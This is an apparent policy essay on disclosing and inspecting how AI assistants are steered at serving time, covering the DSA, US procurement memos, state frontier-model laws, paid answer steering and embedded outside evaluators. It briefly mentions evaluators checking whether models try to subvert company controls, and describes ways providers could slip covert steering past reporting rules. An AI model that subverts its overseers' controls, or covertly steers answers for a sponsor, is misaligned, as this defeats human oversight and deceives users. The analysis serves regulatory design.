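Many ChatGPT answers involve no web search, and lawyers disagree about whether the DSA's stricter duties cover them. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that answers prompts "including by searching the web". Pinsent Masons quotes this description but does not say where the duties stop.

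The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* takes the narrow view that the designation covers the parts of ChatGPT that retrieve information but not the parts that converse. The wording of the definition supports this, because a model that answers from its weights isn't searching any website. The user count also supports it, because the 159.1 million are search users.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argued for a wider reading before the designation. They say a model trained on much of the internet stores and retrieves knowledge much like a search index, so people use it for the same purpose. They cite an estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries. They describe quite well why people use chatbots, but their argument stretches the legal definition, which refers to searching websites, not to answering questions in general.

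Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that chat could instead count as a "related system" of the search engine, which would bring it into the risk assessment without a separate designation. They also observe that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. This seems the strongest argument for covering at least the shared parts of the stack, since the same model, sampler and filters may serve both search and chat answers. No court has ruled on how the definition applies to generative AI, as Verfassungsblog noted in February.

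The answer matters because an operator can use different policies in the two modes, as Anthropic's apps do with their system prompts. If the narrow reading is right, a company could steer only the answers its model gives without searching, which the DSA's risk assessment would not cover. The AI Office could still examine both kinds of answer under the AI Act.

### What US agencies can ask as customers

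The US federal government has asked about system prompts more directly than most regulators, but as a buyer. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A hidden instruction to favour one party would clearly be a problem under this rule, but an openly displayed one might not be.

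*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget director, explains how agencies should apply the order. The memorandum, M-26-04, covers any language model an agency buys, however it is deployed, except in national security systems. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or system, user guidance and a way to report bad outputs.

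An agency that needs more may ask about system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and changes made to satisfy a foreign government. If the vendor didn't develop the model, the agency may also ask what the vendor added, such as prompts, classifiers or fine-tuning. Where practicable, agencies should avoid forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. The memorandum is close to what Camargo recommends, because agencies' questions are directed at the controls around the model and mostly not at the weights.

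It doesn't mention logit adjustments, activation steering or routing by name. Its lists are only examples, so an agency could ask about any of these that affected truthfulness or neutrality. Paid promotion of accounting software is a harder case, because it has nothing to do with ideology and might not make any individual statement false.

Agencies should make the relevant requirements material to payment, so they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation. A vendor that knowingly lied about its prompts could also face a claim for defrauding the government. These penalties are serious incentives to answer honestly, but they don't let the agency check the answer. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

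Under the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), officials have had to include a standard clause in new contracts since 8 May 2026 where AI is a predominant part of the purchase. The contractor must describe, on request, the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behaviour. It must also give advance written notice of significant changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or moderation settings if the changes are likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. Subcontractors at every level have the same duties.

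The list of changes that require notice does not include system prompts. A contractor could describe its prompt to the department, rewrite it later and arguably not have to give notice unless the new text also changed a safety policy. The department would find out only if it asked again. For now, the department has also left out management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories.

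The contractor tests its own system for bias and checks every year that it still complies. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises the federal policy as a whole on the same grounds, arguing that a vendor that benefits from good results should not evaluate them. An earlier memorandum required independent evaluation of AI purchases, but M-26-04 doesn't repeat that requirement for language models. Hickok's organisation had campaigned for independent checks, so she is not neutral, but her criticism matches the text.

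She also objects that agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Most major developers already had government contracts when the memorandum appeared. xAI's 18-month agreement to supply Grok, for example, dates from September 2025 and would run into 2027. In addition, users usually complain to the vendor, so an agency may not learn that several people have seen the same fault.

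### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to the model and its developer. It covers models above a training-compute threshold. Compute used to fine-tune or otherwise modify the model counts towards that threshold, but adding a system prompt or logit rule does not. A company that only hosts someone else's open model isn't a frontier developer and has no duties under this law.

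Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Developers must also publish a report before they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", and large developers explain in their frameworks how they apply it, so a company could decide that changes to prompts and routing never qualify.

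Some changes made only at serving time could still have legal consequences. Suppose a developer's framework relies on a classifier to block help with biological weapons, and the developer switches the classifier off without retraining the model. It might then be breaking its own framework, which would violate SB 53, and its public statements about the risk could become misleading. If a serving fault led to a critical safety incident, the developer would normally have to report it to the state within 15 days.

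New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, is due to take effect in January 2027. It shortens the reporting time to 72 hours and places oversight in a new office within the state's financial regulator. It has the same basic limit as California's law, because its duties concern catastrophic harm from frontier models.

Neither law would cover outdated instructions like those that led Grok to praise Hitler in July 2025, or a paid preference for product B. To act against hidden promotion, state authorities would have to rely on general laws against deceptive business practices. These laws apply to the service whatever model it runs, and they usually let investigators demand documents.

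## Choices in designing disclosure and inspection rules

State investigators can demand documents about paid promotion of product B, but only if the provider has written records of it. A law for served AI systems would have to specify what influence a provider must disclose, which changes it must report, who may read the details, and how to protect users' conversations. It would also have to specify which firm is responsible for a policy when several firms run parts of the stack.

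### Paid influence on answers

Camargo calls the kind of influence in the running example Probability Placement. A commercial policy that users don't know about shifts the probabilities behind an answer that looks like the assistant's independent judgement. The assistant may become more likely to name B or rank it first. It may also pair B with words such as "reliable", mention A's drawbacks while leaving out the same drawbacks in B, or keep favouring B however the user rephrases the question.

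With a labelled advertisement, the user can see where the paid part starts and stops. A token auction, which Dütting and colleagues proposed in 2024, sells influence over individual words, but for text that is meant to be advertising. As Camargo describes it, each advertiser submits a bid and a language model's probabilities for the next token, and the auction combines them. One simple way to do this would be an average weighted by the bids:

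$$q(w) = \frac{\sum_i b_i\,p_i(w)}{\sum_i b_i}$$

Here $b_i$ is advertiser $i$'s bid and $p_i(w)$ is the probability its model gives to token $w$. Suppose B's maker bids 2 and wants probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for A, B and C, while A's maker bids 1 and wants 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The advertisement then names A with probability 0.30, B with 0.60 and C with 0.10. The same calculation in an ordinary, unlabelled answer would be Probability Placement. A disclosure rule therefore has to depend on what the provider tells the reader, not on the mathematics.

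ChatGPT shows labelled ads below some answers to adults on the Free and Go plans. Advertisers bid for that space rather than for the wording of the answer. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets what the user wants over several messages, runs the auction and serves the ad. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. By October they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026).

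OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" its responses. By default the model can't see the ad, but a user can share it and ask questions about it. In February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that the most relevant ad would appear first, whereas the current help page also lists advertisers' bids as a factor in ranking.

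Users have to trust that ads are kept separate from answers. An attested inference policy with a complete list of inputs could support that claim by showing that the answering program reads nothing from the advertising system. Such evidence would become more useful if the separation changed. OpenAI said in October that it was exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT. AdExchanger's *OpenAI's New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* reports that in November OpenAI removed a sentence from its shopping documentation saying that ChatGPT selects product results independently and that no OpenAI partnership influences them. OpenAI still says there that the results are not ads. It withdrew a promise by removing the sentence, but the removal doesn't show that anyone is paying for a better position.

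AdExchanger also describes an Amazon product, Conversational Briefs, that lets brands pay to affect relevant AI search outputs. If shoppers can't tell which outputs a brand has paid to affect, the product would come close to Probability Placement, however it works.

American and European rules suggest different forms of disclosure. The US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides call for disclosure when a commercial relationship may affect how consumers interpret a recommendation. For an assistant, that would mean a notice beside the answer, but it is unclear which answers need one. In the running example, the unadjusted model would have recommended B to 35 users in 100, and the payment raises that to 52. With the random seeds, the provider could recompute each answer without the adjustment and label only the ones that changed. But all 52 users would presumably want to know that B's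 maker is paying, so labelling every recommendation of B seems simpler and fairer.

The EU's rules on recommender systems require online platforms to explain the main parameters behind their rankings, whether or not money is involved. Camargo suggests that a future rule could extend this requirement to policies that systematically favour certain products, arguments or framings, though he does not claim that current law does so. Such a rule would cover political instructions that nobody paid for, which an advertising rule would miss. Its weakness is that these explanations usually appear in the terms of service, where someone choosing accounting software is unlikely to look.

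A label for paid influence and a public description of steering on contested subjects would cover most of what users need. A duty to disclose every influence would be worse than either, because almost every line of a system prompt influences answers and a provider could hide a sponsor's role among details about formatting. Lawmakers could also ban paid influence on answers, which would make OpenAI's current promise a legal duty, but an authority would need the same evidence to enforce a ban as a label.

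### Which changes a provider must report

Suppose that in one week a provider corrects a typo in the system prompt, adds an instruction to discuss a proposed tax mainly in terms of its cost to business, and installs a router that sends short questions to a smaller model.

A rule could require a report whenever a listed component changes. This is easy to administer, because the hashes in a deployment manifest show which component changed and nobody has to judge whether the change is important. But the typing correction changes the prompt's hash just as the political instruction does, and officials who receive thousands of trivial notices will stop reading them. The list also has to be complete. MIRI's essay on TEEs points out that feature flags and environment variables, settings that can alter a program's behaviour without a new version, may matter as much as the main code. A provider could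 avoid a rule that covered only "prompts and filters" by making the same change through a flag.

The alternative is to require a report when the outputs change by more than a set amount. This rule would not require a report for the typing correction, and it can catch a harmful change to a component that nobody thought to list. Whether it catches a change depends on the tests, however. The tax instruction affects so few questions that a general benchmark would probably miss it. The router might barely change average quality while giving noticeably worse answers to people who ask short, difficult questions. Testing more subjects separately helps, but if a provider tests 200 subjects with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, an edit with no effect will still set off about ten alarms. A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but requires more answers per subject to detect the same change.

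A provider could also divide a large change into small ones. Instead of adding 0.69 to B's logit at once, it could add 0.069 in each of ten updates. Each update would raise B's share by less than two percentage points, but together they would raise it by 17. If a rule required a report only when the share changed by at least three points from one version to the next, the provider would never have to report. The rule has to compare each version with a fixed baseline, such as the last version the authority reviewed.

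These problems are easier to manage if the law separates recording a change from reporting it. Logging a hash takes almost no resources, so the provider can log every edit, including the typing correction. It would report some kinds of change regardless of their measured effect, including paid influence, political instructions, weaker safety filters and new rules for choosing a model. It would report other changes only if tests showed a large enough shift from the baseline. The provider might still describe a political instruction as an edit for clarity, so an auditor should be able to pick log entries at random and compare the text with the description.

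The deadline for giving notice of a change could depend on its urgency. When Grok began praising Hitler in July 2025, xAI needed to remove the instructions behind it immediately, and requiring approval first would have prolonged the damage. The rules could therefore let providers give notice of emergency repairs afterwards. A new sponsorship is never that urgent, so the rules could reasonably require notice before it starts.

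Neither kind of trigger would have covered the edit to OpenAI's shopping documentation, because a help page is not part of the serving stack and its wording does not affect the outputs. If users and authorities are supposed to rely on public statements about how an assistant selects its answers, withdrawing such a statement should itself count as a material change.

### Who gets to read the policy

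Publishing the policy lets the largest number of people look for problems, without needing anyone's permission. Providers object that publishing filters helps people evade them. That is a good reason to keep a classifier's weights and exact threshold secret. A person with a copy of the classifier can try thousands of phrasings in private and send only the one that works, while a person attacking the live service has to make each attempt where the provider can see it and close the account.

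The risk that disclosure will help people evade a filter is a much weaker reason to hide which subjects the filter covers, what happens to a blocked request and how often the filter makes mistakes. Anthropic disclosed the first two for Claude Fable 5, and anyone trying to write an exploit would have discovered the block at the first attempt. This objection does not apply to paid steering, because users who learned to avoid a hidden bonus for a sponsor would only be getting the unsponsored answer. Retrieval rules fall in between. AdExchanger reports massive demand from marketers for services that influence how AI search presents their brands, and publishing the exact formula for ranking sources would help them manipulate the results.

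Some secrets may also be valuable to competitors. Camargo's manifest of commitments is a compromise, because everyone can see when a component changed but only authorised auditors can find out how. The public would have to trust the auditor's competence and independence, and might get a verdict without the evidence for it. The auditor would also tend to look only at the components in the manifest.

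People working inside the company can notice what is missing from the list. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, and cites as an example whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. This is close to the argument for inspecting served systems, although Apollo, which evaluates AI models, is mainly worried about a company losing control of its AI.

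In October 2026 Anthropic gave such access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, but it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the two sides agreed on the categories in advance, and that METR's other researchers can't see the team's work, even if they work with Anthropic on something else.

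Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and that Goodfire will analyse models during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that it has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

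*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, gives the terms for Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

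OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the company hasn't provided it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. The criticism seems fair, because a person who wants to report a hidden policy may not want the company to know about the conversation.

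Redaction can also leave readers with little to check. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. METR's assessment was separate from the resident evaluators' work, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, so it doesn't show how the narrower October terms will work.

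The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that information a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks. The same conflict would arise over an inference policy, since a routing rule might be both a trade secret and the only explanation for a complaint. A law could let the company hide the rule's exact wording but not the fact that payment, nationality or political content affects routing.

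Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers, whereas AI companies choose their own evaluators and negotiate the terms. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and announces that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. Yet Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Evaluators would be more convincingly independent if a public levy on large providers funded them and an authority chose them.

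None of the assignments the companies have described concerns paid or political steering in a consumer product. METR's staff at Anthropic could plausibly examine system prompts, filters and routing, which are not on the reported list of exclusions. An authority would still need published descriptions and commitments for the many smaller providers that will never have six outside evaluators on site.

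### Enforcing a rule without reading conversations

An inspector can usually test whether an AI system favours a particular party by asking it invented questions, without reading users' conversations. Rules against misuse are harder to enforce this way because the evidence is often in those conversations.

MIRI's essay on TEEs, which gives one research fellow's views, argues that enforcement could apply to the process instead. The law would require every request to pass through approved access controls, safety filters and logging software inside a TEE, and the hardware would attest that this software ran. Flagged material would go to a second private system, which would decide what to do under its own attested privacy rules. Users could prove they are old enough with a zero-knowledge proof from a separate identity checker, so neither the provider nor the auditor would have to connect a name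 with a conversation. The auditor would check the software and the attestations, much as a user's own device does. The essay suggests that outsiders could also use this method to check that a government is not misusing AI for surveillance.

The obvious objection is that software that examines every conversation and reports some of them is surveillance, even if no person reads most of the text. The fellow calls the loss of privacy in the name of AI governance one of the worst possible failures. But attestation would not prevent a government from adding criticism of its leaders to the list of things to report, because the hardware would only confirm that the new filter had run.

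The problem is worse when offences are rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Out of a billion conversations, it would flag 9,000 dangerous ones and about a million harmless ones, so more than 99% of the flagged conversations would be harmless. A second automated check that wrongly flagged only 1% of those harmless conversations would cut their number to about 10,000, but if human review came next, reviewers would still read many innocent people's conversations.

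MIRI's essay warns that the timing and volume of requests can identify users, and an audit log of every request would record both, even if it contained no text. A privacy-preserving rule would therefore have to limit what leaves the protected area and how long anyone may keep it. It should also require publication of the categories that trigger a report, even if the classifier stays secret. With those limits, attested enforcement looks clearly better than giving officials access to stored chats, though without them it could make surveillance cheaper and more reliable.

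### When several firms share the stack

Suppose again that the integrator of the accounting assistant adds a hidden instruction to mention B first, and that separate firms trained the model and run it. The customer knows only the integrator.

Making the integrator responsible for everything is simple for the customer, and the integrator can try to recover its losses from its suppliers. But a small integrator has little power to inspect a large provider. When Anthropic's routing fault sent requests to the wrong servers in 2025, firms that had built products on Claude could not have diagnosed it themselves. Making each firm responsible only for its own layer is fairer in principle, but the firms can then blame one another, and it is often impossible to tell from the outputs alone who is right.

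A workable rule could hold the integrator responsible unless it produces evidence that shifts responsibility to the provider. If signed records showed that the request did not mention B when it left the integrator and that the provider added the mention, the provider would be responsible. Integrators would then have a strong reason to demand receipts and notice of changes from their suppliers, and providers that refused to supply them would be at a disadvantage.

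The provider shouldn't automatically be responsible for an instruction that it only processed. In a confidential service, it may have promised customers that it can't read their instructions. It would have to run the request as received, declare its own additions and preserve the evidence. The developer of an open model has even less control over what hosts do, so it should be responsible for the weights and the defaults it supplies, including the chat template, but not for prompts that others write.

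B's maker belongs on the list too. If it paid the integrator for the instruction and knew users would not be told, it helped create the deception without touching any part of the serving stack. Its payment records may be the easiest evidence to find.
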